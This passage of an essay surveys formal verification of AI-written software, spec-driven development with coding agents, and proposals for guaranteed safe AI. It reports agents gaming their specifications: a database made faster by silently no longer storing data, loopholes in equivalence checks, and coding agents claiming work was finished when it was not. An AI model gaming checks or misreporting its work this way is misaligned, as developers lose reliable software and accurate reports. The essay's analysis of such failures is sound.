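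Like Microsoft's rules for drivers, the specification is useful because the programmers were already trying to write a working library. A library whose functions all return without doing anything would also satisfy it. Similarly, an agent can fix a crash on a damaged file by making the library reject that file, or by making it reject every file that looks slightly unusual. The no-crash proof succeeds either way, so someone still has to check that the repaired library reads the files people actually have.

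### RISC-V programs and the computers people use

Each theorem covers only the calls that its harness makes. If the harness closes every picture once, the theorem doesn't cover an application that closes one twice. *Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses suit verification at all. Programmers wrote them to provoke crashes, and probably gave little thought to whether they used the library the way applications do.

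Claude also proved the theorems only for single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different C library. The theorems don't cover the machine instructions a compiler produces for those processors, though fixing a bug in the source code still helps everyone.

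Zellic and V12 have started to prove similar theorems for x86, where even simple routines can be complicated. On RISC-V, the routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. The x86 version that Zellic analysed has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. Zellic's first published theorem covers a complete run of a program, but it assumes, among other things, that the program runs on the exact processor the team used.

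That theorem also allows the program to crash while the C library is starting up, before the program's main function begins. A program that always crashed at that point could therefore satisfy the theorem. In this case, one successful run is enough to rule that out, but a reader has to notice the exception first.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel much confidence when he hears that a system has been verified, because people use "verified" to mean many different things. For most of the 123 libraries that Claude verified, the theorems establish something closer to "this test never fails", though someone who hears "verified" might well assume that the libraries do their jobs correctly.

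### Security properties of Signal's code

Google DeepMind chose a much richer specification for its own project. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had verified the core encryption of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method.

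EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. DeepMind's summary of the announcement puts the figure at over three million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and a description of what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the type of processor found in most phones.

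The theorems cover two parts of Signal's protocol. In the handshake, two people's devices agree on a first secret key. After that, the devices keep replacing their keys as messages go back and forth. The proofs examined four properties:

- Confidentiality: an attacker can't read the messages.
- Authenticity: an attacker can't forge a message from either person.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
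- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the devices have exchanged fresh secrets.

The proofs of these properties cover any attacker program that runs in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and they assume that the underlying cryptographic functions are hard to break. A separate theorem covers an attacker with a future quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the handshake. Its proof is symbolic, which means it assumes that nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the right key, as Lowe did when he analysed the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

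DeepMind also checked that its specifications could reject buggy code. The team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each version violated one of the symbolic theorems. A specification loose enough to allow anything would have failed this test. But the team already knew about both bugs, so the test couldn't reveal a requirement that nobody had thought of.

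Starting from the compiled program avoids one of the mistakes in the 2005 Wi-Fi proof, whose model left out a step that real devices performed. If Signal's compiled code resets a counter, the proof must account for the reset. But the program is a small command-line tool that uses Signal's library to start one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. The proof doesn't cover group chats or the Signal app.

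The theorems don't cover key generation either. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read everything its owner sent, and every theorem would still be true. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely.

Signal was a good choice for such a project because cryptographers have spent years working out what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee, whereas payroll software has no comparable literature. Signal's engineers could also judge whether the method made sense.

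### Two bugs outside lean-zip's proofs

A small experiment gives a direct view of where errors remain in software that AI has both written and verified. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean and without human help. They proved that for any data d smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

This equation would also hold for a compression program that left data unchanged. It doesn't require files to get smaller or to be readable by other programs, though lean-zip has further proofs about parts of its compression method. Claude proved a different type of theorem about the version of zlib in the Linux kernel. According to OpenNET, the theorem shows that the code conforms to RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. That specification was written so that programs could exchange files,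 and programmers have used it since 1996.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan had Claude attack lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation because he thought Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of more than 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

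One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the real size of the file.

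The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again at 0. If a malicious archive claims the largest possible size, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them. This can overwrite other data in memory, which attackers often exploit. The bug was in every version of Lean until then. Gopinathan reported it, and a developer proposed a fix.

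Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in verified distributed systems, and AI authorship doesn't seem to have changed it. But now that proofs take less work, it is practical to verify more of a system. The theorems from Anthropic and Theorem cover the whole compiled program, including its libraries, so nobody could have proved a similar theorem about lean-zip's archive reader until both bugs were fixed.

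### Errors that never cause a crash

Covering the same property more thoroughly would not catch errors in programs that run smoothly but give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls it a "logic bug" when software breaks the implicit rules about how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

The compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, should reject any program that could read memory after giving it up, unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found a five-line program that reads memory after giving it up, with no unsafe code. The compiler had been accepting such programs for more than seven years. It accepted them without crashing, so a proof that the compiler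 never crashes would not have exposed the bug.

Claude also found over 100 flaws in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which inspects small programs before the kernel runs them. There too, the dangerous mistake is approving a program that the verifier should reject.

Anthropic tested four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. According to Faisal, the top two were asking the model to read the code for flaws and asking it to write an informal proof that the code was correct. When the model couldn't complete a proof, the gap often pointed to a bug. The engineers who proved properties of the SHOLIS specification had noticed wrong behaviour in much the same way, and an AI can apparently do some of this too.

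It still needs some idea of what the software is for. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an earlier project in which Claude worked this out from the names of functions and their documentation, then wrote tests for the properties it expected. The tests caught wrong results from functions that ran without any sign of trouble. One, in NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution that contains only positive ones. Another, in a different library, was supposed to split a collection into pieces but returned the first piece over and over.

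Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and judged 56% valid. The share was 86% among the reports that Claude had ranked highest.

One of the invalid reports concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. Claude expected Easter to fall on a Sunday, but for some years the function returned another day. The maintainers answered that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar, whose days of the week don't line up with those of the modern calendar. Claude's expectation was reasonable, and nothing it had read contradicted it. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

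People also leave things out. In Maaz and colleagues' own introductory example, a test for a sorting function checks only that the result is in order, so an empty list would pass.

Some software has no independent specification. Python's reference manual barely covers unusual cases, so in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. In Andrews and Zhang (2026), *Formalizing CPython*, AI agents translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line, compared each translation with CPython on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about the translation. They have covered 4,071 functions, or about 16% of CPython.

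This project led to 418 bug reports, even though a faithful copy contains the same bugs as the original. To prove a theorem, the agents had to state what a function does in every case, including awkward ones such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. About 55 of the reported bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory, so they are clearly wrong even without a specification. For many of the others, the maintainers will have to decide whether the odd behaviour is a mistake or part of the language.

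### One specification for a whole class of tasks

If an existing program already does what people want, its behaviour can serve as the specification for a new version. Theorem's *lf-lean* builds on this idea. Instead of writing a specification for each task, people write and review one specification generator for a whole class of tasks. For translation between programming languages, the generator takes any old program and produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. In the simplest case this is

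for every input x, new(x) = old(x)

Suppose the old program removes duplicates from a list, which Lahiri's example showed can be understood in two ways. The translator doesn't have to choose between them, because the old program already implements one. If its author chose the wrong one, the new program will have the same error, along with a proof that it behaves like the old program.

Theorem used AI agents to translate all 1,276 formal statements in a textbook about programming and logic from Rocq to Lean. An agent wrote each translation, a tool converted it back into Rocq so that both versions were in the same language, and the agent then had to prove them equivalent. The agents completed 97% of the statements by themselves. People spent about 15 hours on six very hard ones, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years to do everything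 by hand. The 15 hours don't include the work of building the generator.

Defining "equivalent" was the delicate part. The two languages store data differently, so the versions can't be strictly equal. Mathematicians would normally ask for an isomorphism, a way to convert each item into its counterpart and back without losing anything. For example, it is easy to convert between an old program's 1 and 0 and a new program's true and false.

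But this definition is too loose for logical statements. Any two true statements count as isomorphic, so an agent could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and pass. Theorem therefore also required the parts of a statement to match. If the original applies an operation F to A and B, the translation must apply a matching operation to matching parts, and the two operations must agree on all other inputs too.

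Because people review only the generator, a reviewer who had missed this loophole would have let it into every generated specification. But as with Microsoft's locking rule, a company can justify having several experts study a generator that it will use thousands of times.

The method applies to tasks meant to preserve a program's behaviour. Besides translation, Theorem lists making a program faster, reorganising its code and splitting its work among several processors. Theorem also argues that new features often leave most existing behaviour unchanged, so much of their specification follows from the old one. This seems right for the parts that don't change. If a developer adds a delete button to a photo app, a generator could require everything else to work as before, but somebody would still have to specify who may press the button.

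A textbook is also an easy test because Rocq and Lean both have exact definitions. A company that wants to replace an old payroll program would first need a formal model of the language it was written in. The program may also depend on a database, a printer or a clerk who corrects its output every month.

### How much people still have to read

The table compares each project's proofs with what people still have to examine, and includes seL4, whose proofs people wrote.

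| Project | Lines of proof | What people still have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 165,000 | 4,900 lines of specification |
| lf-lean | 215,000 | The specification generator |
| xv6 | 1.6 million | The main theorem and a model of the hardware |
| Signal | 6.5 million | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |
| 123 open-source libraries | 180 million | 239 harnesses, the theorem statements and a model of RISC-V and Linux |

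The Signal proof has 250 lines for every trusted line, compared with about 34 for seL4. The ratios aren't quite comparable, because Signal's 26,000 trusted lines include the description of the processor and seL4's 4,900 don't.

Reading 26,000 lines is still a lot of work. At 100 lines an hour, it would take one person 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, while the whole project took four weeks. Part of that effort should carry over to later projects. As Leip points out, every later proof about the same type of processor can reuse the processor model, so only the statements about each new program need fresh attention.

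Even widely used formal models contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports on proofs about xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. The proofs revealed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that the proofs relied on. An error in the model that made the proof easier could have gone unnoticed.

The xv6 project also suggests what people do when they no longer write proofs. AI agents wrote 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of code, and the researchers didn't have to inspect the Rocq. But they planned the whole proof in detail and were closely involved in designing its specifications and intermediate layers. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. This supports Tolmach and Klaus's claim that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and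 the choice of assumptions.

AI-written proofs can also make some of this work easier. On SHOLIS, proving properties of the specification exposed faults that careful reviews had missed, but few projects could afford such proofs at the time. A company could now have an AI test a payroll specification against dozens of simple expectations, such as "no employee receives two salaries for the same month". If the AI found a counterexample, such as an employee who changes departments halfway through a month, the payroll manager could decide whether it was a mistake without reading any Lean. She would still have to think of the expectation, or at least recognise that it was right when the AI suggested it.

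## Natural-language specifications for coding agents

Most people who practise spec-driven development write their specifications in ordinary language rather than in a formal language such as Lean or TLA+. The specification is usually a Markdown file, which a coding agent reads directly. No tool can prove that a program satisfies such a text, so developers depend on the agent's interpretation, on tests and on whatever code they read themselves.

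The practice has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Developers added 92% of the files in 2026. A single app generator accounts for nearly a fifth of the repositories, so the total overstates how many teams deliberately chose to work this way.

### From specification to code

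Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec all divide the work into stages. Suppose the developer of a photo app wants users to be able to recover photos they have deleted:

1. Specification: she describes the feature in a few sentences, and the agent drafts a document about who can recover a photo and for how long. She corrects the draft.
2. Plan: the agent proposes a design, for example to mark deleted photos with a date and erase them in a nightly clean-up.
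3. Tasks: the agent splits the plan into steps, such as adding the date to the database and changing the delete button.
4. Code: the agent carries out the steps and runs tests.

The tools differ mainly in what they keep. Kiro stores the first three stages in requirements.md, design.md and tasks.md, with one set of files for each feature, and updates them when the feature changes. Spec Kit creates a new numbered folder for each change and lets the team decide whether to update the old ones. It also has a "constitution", a list of principles for the whole project. OpenSpec users also write a specification for each change, which the tool then merges into a lasting description of that part of the system before archiving the original.

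Small differences in wording can matter. A developer interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) said their team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. The tools' templates don't help developers judge whether they have written enough, and an agent often fills a gap with its own assumption when it should ask.

### EARS sentences and the tests derived from them

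Kiro writes its requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce developed it while working on requirements for jet engine controls, and published it in 2009. EARS has five basic sentence patterns.

| Pattern | Example from a photo app |
|---|---|
| Always true | The system shall store each photo under its uploader's ID. |
| When something happens | When the uploader deletes a photo, the system shall move it to the trash. |
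| While a condition lasts | While a photo is in the trash, the system shall hide it from other users. |
| If something goes wrong | If an upload exceeds 10 megabytes, then the system shall reject it. |
| Where a feature is included | Where the user has a paid account, the system shall keep deleted photos for 90 days. |

The patterns force a writer to name both the circumstances and the response. In an example from Silva (2026), the system must answer an invalid login with error code 401 within 100 milliseconds, and a test can check both the code and the time. But the patterns don't help much with requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, none of the five sentences in the table defines who may see a photo that isn't in the trash.

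Kiro can also turn such sentences into property-based tests, which check a general claim on many random inputs. The sentence about the trash becomes something like this:

for every photo p and every user u other than its uploader, if p is in the trash, then u cannot see p

A testing tool then generates hundreds of photos and users and looks for a case where the claim fails. Amazon tested ShardStore in a similar way, but used a reference model to determine the right answers.

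If an agent derives its tests from code it has just written, the tests may confirm whatever the code does. The method in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) avoids this by deriving properties from the specification alone and then turning them into tests. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, likewise attribute the effectiveness of AI-written tests to grounding them in the specification. Tests written this way are more independent of the code, but they will still miss any requirement that the specification omits.

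AI-written tests can also miss coding errors. *SWE-Mutation* (2026) measured how many deliberately planted faults such tests detect. On average, tests written by seven models detected 71% of faults planted by conventional methods, but only 40% of more realistic ones planted by an AI agent. At least one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, dates from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Still, the gap suggests that how well tests detect simple faults is a poor guide to how well they detect realistic ones.

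### Who writes and reads the specifications

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google studied how developers use these tools in practice, since most earlier evidence came from the tools' makers. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released a tool of their own, and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments. From their large collection, they selected 266 popular repositories in which people had changed the specifications at least ten times. These repositories contained 36,890 specification files, 89% of them from OpenSpec or Spec Kit.

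Agents drafted most of the interviewees' specifications, while people explained what they wanted and corrected the drafts. Most tool users then read only parts of the specification or had another AI review it. Those who read all of it typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together.

The repositories contain little evidence of human review. Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines. Neither number measures how carefully anyone read a file, and teams may have discussed the files elsewhere.

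Length only partly explains why developers don't read specifications in full. Excluding OpenSpec's archives, the typical repository had 19 specifications of 673 words each, about an hour's reading in total. But developers also have plans, task lists and code to read. One interviewee said of an agent's output, "a thousand lines of changes in one operation, I'm not reading it."

Even careful reviews miss faults, as the SHOLIS engineers found when proofs exposed some that two formal reviews had overlooked. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examined the records of a process in which documents had to pass review. Six times, a new review reported problems serious enough to block the work although the previous one had reported none. Some of these problems may have come from revisions between the reviews.

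Nearly all the interviewees relied on tests written by agents to check the code, and only some also read the code. Some interviewees insisted that an agent must not review its own work, to keep one misunderstanding from ending up in the specification, the program and the tests.

#### Implementation detail

OpenSpec's and Spec Kit's instructions tell users to leave implementation details for the plan, but many users put them in the specification. Agarwal and colleagues had an AI model judge 1,000 of the specifications and estimated from its answers that 77.6% contain implementation detail. In 58.2% of specifications, the detail fills a section or more. Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular functions, files, data structures or library versions.

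The interviewees sensibly added detail where they didn't trust the agent to find a good solution, or where it lacked information, such as how to call the company's internal services. The first reason should matter less as models improve, but the second won't go away. But a document that names a function goes out of date when someone renames the function, even if the app's behavior doesn't change.

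#### Where people skip the specification

Most users also wrote specifications selectively. An estimated 82% of the files describe new features, and interviewees commonly skipped the process for bugs and small tasks. One said that in an emergency "there is no time for spec-driven development". An urgent fix can change what the software does without anyone recording the change, and even a small fix may affect features described in several other documents.

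### Specifications that go out of date

In the 266 repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. Much of this may reflect how OpenSpec archives finished changes rather than neglect. When OpenSpec archives a change, it moves the file, and the recorded history restarts at the new location. The sample contains 19,067 of these archived records, almost three times as many as OpenSpec's lasting descriptions, and they don't need revising because the work they describe is finished.

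The interviews are better evidence. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two problems that most participants had met in some form. If a specification says that a login expires after 30 minutes and the agent sets the limit to 60, the agent has departed from the specification. If someone later changes the limit to 60 on purpose but doesn't update the specification, the specification has decayed. A check can detect that the two numbers differ, but a person has to decide which is right.

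Such checks are also hard to automate for prose. CCF's developers could compare a formal specification with the running program at every change. To compare a Markdown document with code, an AI model has to interpret both, and several programs can fit an ambiguous sentence. One tool maker said his tool's verification command worked about half the time.

In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele describes how, after six months, the accumulated requirements, designs, plans and task lists amount to a second system next to the code. An agent may read all of them and try to follow both an abandoned design and the current one. An article published by O'Reilly recommends deleting most of the build plan once the code and tests exist, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as the business reasons for a rule, safety constraints and things the software is deliberately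 not meant to do.

### Evidence on results

Most of the interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable. They reported less debugging and said agents could finish longer tasks with less supervision. But the models had improved over the same period, and the interviewees couldn't separate the two effects. A team on Reddit that had compared the methods for months found that working from specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

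Some of the benefit may come from writing the specification, even if the agent never sees it. Interviewees said that correcting an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups. In the first, the agent gets the developer's specification. In the second, the developer writes a specification but the agent doesn't get it, and in the third there is no specification. If the first two groups did equally well, developers could get the same benefit from any method that made them think before they started.

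Teams benefited too, though mostly in the few organisations where specifications passed between developers and other staff. A product owner told one developer, "Now I see what my developers are doing." Developers who tried to introduce the method alone often found that their colleagues didn't want to change how they worked.

Hill (2026) studied 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 119 open-source projects to test whether spec-driven development reduces defects. The sample is much larger than the interview study's, but Hill identified spec-driven development by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the description. A careful programmer who has never used an AI agent could include all of these, so Agarwal and colleagues caution against comparing Hill's results with theirs.

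Better specifications seem to help on some tasks. According to a post on Daniel Vaughan's website, Zhao Tian's WiseSpec system improved agents' specifications and raised their resolution rate on software issues by about 13%.

Agents also still fail to build what people ask for. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create and modify other AI agents from written requirements, and none came close to meeting all of them. Some solutions handled the examples the coding agent could see but not others, and some looked complete but had nothing working behind the interface. The coding agents also claimed to have finished when they hadn't. Building a whole agent is demanding, so failing at it is little evidence that a coding agent would fail to add a delete button. Still, these results mean that a developer with a faulty app can't yet assume the specification is to blame.

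### Requirements that arrive after coding starts

Users rarely state all their requirements at the start. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) analyses real coding work, including 34 tasks that took more than one session. In 33 of the 40 later sessions, the user substantially changed the requirements by adding behaviour, replacing earlier requests or clarifying conditions.

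*Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents rework their code after a new requirement arrives. The study replayed agents' edits in 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real work by open-source developers, to reconstruct the code as it stood when each new requirement arrived. In the next five edits, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines that they had written earlier. The average was 29.4 after comparable edits without a new requirement. *The 2× Rework Tax* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the study in detail.

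The ratio is therefore 57.5 / 29.4 ≈ 1.96, but it's uncertain. With stricter matching it falls to 1.66, and the confidence interval just includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The count also includes many lines that only looked deleted, for example because someone had renamed a file.

About half of the late requirements narrowed down something the agent had already built, and a third added something new. Only 11% contradicted what the user had said before. The researchers attributed 82% of the requirements they could classify to the user's preferences and 16% to seeing the partly finished program. Vaughan concludes that users could nearly always have stated these preferences at the start. That seems too strong, because people often discover a preference only when they see something concrete, and we can't tell from a transcript when a user first had it.

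Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 25 tasks, in which agents received an extra constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that got it late changed 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for those that had it from the start. Their final programs passed 92.9% of tests, compared with 95.0% for the others. One of the two agents changed fewer lines overall when the constraint came late. On small tasks like these, a late requirement causes an agent few problems.

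An agent can also break working features when it implements a new requirement. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests for this by giving agents the same final requirements in three ways. In the first, the user states everything at the start. In the second, the user adds requirements one at a time, and the agent must do its own debugging, including checking that the old features still work. In the third, the user also reports problems, which in ordinary work would require the user to retest the old features.

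*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) gives an example of a requirement that planning would probably not have revealed. On the third day of building a grading system, a team had a feature that met its specification exactly but wasn't what people needed. Two revisions changed its output from scores for each criterion to readable explanations drafted by AI. The report distinguishes requirements that a team can know in advance, such as legal rules, from those it can discover only by using the software. For the second kind, having an agent build something quickly may be the best way to find out what to specify.

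### The database that stopped storing data

People leave some requirements out of a specification because they seem too obvious to mention. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed the tests but was useless.

Tests could miss a database's failure to save data to disk. A typical database test saves a record and reads it back while the program is still running, so a program that keeps everything in memory passes. Saving data so that it survives a power cut is slow because the program has to wait for the disk. If the agent's instructions cover only speed and passing tests, skipping the disk satisfies them well.

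A human programmer would hardly consider speeding up a database by giving up crash safety, since surviving a power cut is much of the reason people use one. Amazon's engineers required that any data ShardStore reported as safely stored must survive a crash, and the same rule would have excluded the agent's faster database. The agent did not need to search for this gap in its specification as an attacker would, because giving up crash safety was the easiest way to gain speed.

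Lorica contrasts this with lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified. The agents repeatedly changed it to make it faster, and after each change they had to prove again that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Without that theorem or an equivalent test, a program that discarded the file would have counted as the fastest. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a program written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Some other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory, which the theorem doesn't restrict.

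### Existing programs as specifications

A developer who wants a faithful copy of an existing program can avoid much of this problem by using the original as the specification, as Theorem did in lf-lean. In 2026 Jarred Sumner had Claude port Bun, his program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. The Zig code already defined many details that no Markdown file would cover, such as the exact behaviour when a file is missing. Much of Bun's test suite is written in JavaScript or TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions.

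The database also had a working original and a set of tests, so having them is not enough. The tasks gave the agents different incentives. An agent porting a program gains little from dropping a feature beyond saving itself work, but an agent asked to make a program faster can improve its result by dropping any feature the tests don't check.

Someone could still have found the mistake by comparing the new database with the original. An engineer could save the same records in both, cut the power, restart them and check which records remained. She would have to think of testing a power cut, but she wouldn't have to write down what should happen afterwards, because she could see what the original did.

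But most specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' sample describe new features, for which there is no old program to consult.

### The comparison with model-driven development

*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* quotes a GitHub statement that describes maintenance in spec-driven development as "evolving specifications" and code as "the last-mile approach". Model-driven development was based on a similar idea in the 1990s and 2000s. Engineers drew diagrams of a system, and a tool generated the code from them.

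In *A Blast from the Past*, Tornhill describes using tools that generate programs from diagrams at two companies. Rough diagrams had helped his colleagues discuss designs and introduce newcomers to the system. Then the tool vendors added a language for the remaining details so that the diagrams could produce complete programs. The diagrams became too bloated to understand and no longer showed the design. Engineers also lost many of the tools they used for ordinary code.

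Tornhill expects the same of strict spec-driven development, in which people maintain the specification instead of the code. Each requirement involves many smaller design decisions. The agent has to guess any that the author leaves out, but a specification that includes them all becomes a long program in an imprecise language. The implementation detail in 77.6% of specifications suggests that this has already begun, although most of those documents are still short.

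He also cites a rule from the software engineer Robert Glass that a 10% increase in a problem's complexity makes the solution 100% more complex. Taken literally, the rule implies that seven such increases would nearly double the problem's complexity (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) but make the solution 2⁷ = 128 times as complex, so it is better treated as a warning than as a measurement.

Model-driven development has worked in some fields. Car makers still generate control software from Simulink models, and the builders of Paris Métro line 14 automatically translated their final B models into Ada. Both notations had exact meanings and suited their problems. Markdown specifications have no exact meaning, so they are a worse source for generated code, but they are much easier for people to read and change.

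Defenders of spec-driven development rely on that second quality. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Marc Brooker (2026), who helped write Amazon's account of its formal methods, answers the related charge that spec-driven development brings back "waterfall" projects, in which teams finish the whole design before they start to code. He says the aim is to make designs explicit and keep revising them as the software develops, with the implementation following from them. An agent can draft a document in minutes and then rewrite the code to match a correction, whereas in the 1990s either job could take a team weeks.

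Agents can also help with the criticism. The O'Reilly article suggests asking one agent for the smallest specification that another could safely build from, including its assumptions and open questions. A different agent should then look for ways a program could meet the written criteria and still violate the intent. It might find the case of the database that never writes to disk.

Easier drafting doesn't answer Tornhill's main objection that programmers come to understand a problem by working on the code. A programmer who spends a week on the trash folder will probably wonder what should happen to photos that several people share. An agent that finishes it in ten minutes may settle the question without mentioning it, and the developer then has to notice the choice in the finished app. The O'Reilly article makes a similar point about teams, where reviewers and testers used to find missing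 requirements by chance while the work went slowly.

Practitioners disagree about how much to write down. Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026) describes one camp that relies on improving agents and minimal structure, and another that prefers detailed specifications. The O'Reilly article suggests writing more for routine data handling, where the right answers are easy to state and test, and less for a new product idea. Payroll would count as routine, so a company could reasonably insist on a detailed specification with a test for every rule. For a new kind of photo app, the company might learn more by having an agent build three rough versions and watching people use them.

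## Proposals to base AI safety on formal specifications

A developer can usually repair the damage when a coding agent builds the wrong app, but that may not be possible when an AI system runs a power grid or designs proteins. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about how much formal methods can help. Some want a powerful system to act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety, which requires a formal specification of what "safe" means.

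### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a family of such proposals its name. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, for example, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts:

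- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Let π be the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let m be the world model. The specification φ gives each pair of π and m a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or bounds that number. If φ is the probability that a self-driving car injures someone in an hour of driving, the verifier might have to show that

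φ(π, m) ≤ 0.0000001

Dalrymple and colleagues think society should set the limit, ideally after public deliberation.

In the vocabulary of requirements engineering, the world model supplies the domain assumptions D and the verifier supplies the proof. The safety specification takes the place of S but is closer to a formal version of the requirement R. S may mention only what the machine can detect or control, while a safety specification may mention anything in the world model, including injuries that the car has no sensor for. The proof therefore covers the step from S to R, which engineers often take informally. But somebody has to define injury or harm mathematically, whereas an ordinary project leaves such words in plain English.

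Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on a separate scale, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 3 on one scale doesn't correspond to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data and program | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
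| 2 | AI that generates causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests with random variations |
| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Fuzzing from outside the system |
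| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a measure of how much remains uncovered |
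| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The Markdown files that developers give to coding agents would be at level 2 for specifications. At the top level for world models, a proof holds in every possible world, so it can't fail because of a false domain assumption. However, such a proof can cover only what the system outputs, not what happens as a result.

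### Hardware that demands a proof

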